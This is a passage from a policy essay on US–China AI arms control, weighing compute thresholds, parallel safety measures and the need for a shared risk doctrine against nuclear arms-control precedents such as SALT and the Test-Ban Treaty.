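The threshold would also go out of date. Suppose the limit is 2 × 10²⁶ operations and today's most worrying models need 10²⁷. If better methods halve the computation required each year, after three years a company could train an equally capable model with 1.25 × 10²⁶ operations, without having to declare it. A rule about training also does not cover improvements that developers get by letting a model compute longer when it answers.

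### Technical exchange or mutual constraints

Some specialists think Washington and Beijing should not attempt any of this yet. MacCarthy and Schonander make the best-developed case for modesty in a July 2026 piece for Brookings. They want government experts from both countries to meet regularly and compare how they test models and contain risks, starting with cyberattacks, errors that could cripple infrastructure, and help with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. They borrow Matt Sheehan's idea of "parallel" action, in which each government adopts a safeguard because it finds the safeguard useful, without requiring the other to do the same.

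They would keep export controls, Chinese access to American models and limits on open-source models out of the talks. They expect Beijing to see any pressure on open-source models as an attempt to hold back its companies. They also reject trading chips for safety measures. Red lines might come later, after the exchanges had built some trust.

In passages that MacCarthy and Schonander quote, former Biden official Chris McGuire aims for agreements that would put "some constraints on China's development of AI" and "modest constraints on U.S. AI capabilities". He would tighten export controls at the same time and keep them out of the safety talks. Paul Triolo suggests a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines on matters such as AI-enabled cyber operations, stolen models and autonomous military escalation. MacCarthy and Schonander think both proposals exceed what the next phase of talks can achieve.

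The modest approach is more likely to start, because it requires nothing that either government has refused. It might also produce tests that a later treaty could use. But parallel action works only on dangers that China and the United States would each address anyway. It can do little when a company or an army gains by taking a risk whose harm would fall on the other country, which is the situation binding limits are meant for.

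McGuire's approach deals with that situation, but it is hard to see why Beijing would accept it while the chip controls tightened. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues more generally that enforcement matters only once both sides are open to a deal in principle. Daley likewise assumes a shared interest in warning without trying to show that one exists.

MacCarthy and Schonander's proposal is more modest than Daley's but requires more agreement about ideas. They reject a treaty and even shared norms, but they want a "common understanding" of a short list of risks, which is a small shared risk doctrine. Under Daley's proposal, governments could sign a binding agreement while disagreeing about almost everything except the value of not being surprised.

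### Does a binding limit need a shared concept?

The argument that binding limits require a shared doctrine begins with the choice of what to count. Governments that want to limit "dangerous" AI could count training operations, scores on a test of hacking ability, or the number of agents at work on the internet. Each measure makes sense only under some theory of the danger. A hacking test is the obvious choice if the worry is a model that can break into power grids, but it is useless if the worry is a loss of political control over information, which also concerns Beijing. Nuclear negotiators could use the concept of strategic stability to explain why a missile with five warheads mattered more than five missiles with one each. The two governments have no equivalent concept for AI that they both accept.

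A shared purpose also helps with cases the drafters did not foresee. Other legal systems handle these by giving a court a vague rule and letting it work out the details, as European governments did with competition law. The US–China agreements have no court, and Washington in particular dislikes giving outsiders such power. At the 1998 conference that founded the International Criminal Court, it pressed for exact definitions of crimes to leave the court less room to interpret them. Without a judge, two governments have to rely on exact rules or an agreed purpose. Exact rules about AI may last only a few years, so the governments have to rely more on the purpose.

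Daley adds a reason to think the problem is worse for AI than it was for missiles. Some nuclear agreements depended partly on both sides accepting parity and mutual vulnerability. If the US and China each believe they might win the AI race outright, neither has accepted anything similar.

The opposing argument is that governments have often limited weapons without agreeing on why. In *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), John Maurer argues that successful agreements have served several purposes at once: disarmament, stability and military advantage. Supporters of the ABM Treaty pursued all three over its lifetime. An official who wanted fewer weapons and one who wanted to hold back the Soviet Union could vote for the same text. On this view, the treaty would have lost some supporters if they had all had to agree on one purpose.

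Coe and Vaynman's cases support the same conclusion. Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but the similar SALT talks succeeded a few years later. Coe and Vaynman attribute the change to satellites, which let each side count the other's missiles without inspectors. If they are right, the superpowers needed better monitoring more than a better theory. A government can likewise detect an undeclared data centre that draws 290 megawatts whether it fears runaway agents or American dominance.

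Those who take this view also argue that governments can keep up with new technology by making agreements short and renegotiating them, as they did with the 1972 freeze on missile launchers, which was to last five years. A two-year agreement on declaring training runs could set a new threshold at each renewal. The two sides would have to bargain over the threshold, but they would not have to agree on what makes AI dangerous.

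The historical evidence gives only limited support to either the argument for observation or the argument for a shared concept. SALT may have succeeded because satellites had improved, but it also required very little, and some scholars think Soviet ideas about nuclear war were changing in the same years. Its success therefore doesn't show that observation would be enough for a limit that required real sacrifice. There is also no shared doctrine that clearly came first and produced the limits.

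A rule on declaring training runs could probably start without a shared doctrine, but it would need an agreed way to count operations and to add up a run spread over several sites. Governments have worked on such methods before agreeing on policy. A group of scientific experts spent two decades testing ideas for detecting nuclear explosions, and the negotiators of the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty later used many of them. Daley wants a much faster version for AI, perhaps starting with unofficial or parallel national exercises. The SI Dialogue could take this on without either government changing its account of the danger.

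A shared doctrine would help the two governments draft a binding commitment to human control over nuclear use. If both agreed that a misleading warning is as dangerous as a machine that can launch nuclear weapons, they would have a reason to write something like Article 5 and a way to interpret it. But neither would be able to see any more of the other's command system, so each would still have to trust the other's word that it was complying.
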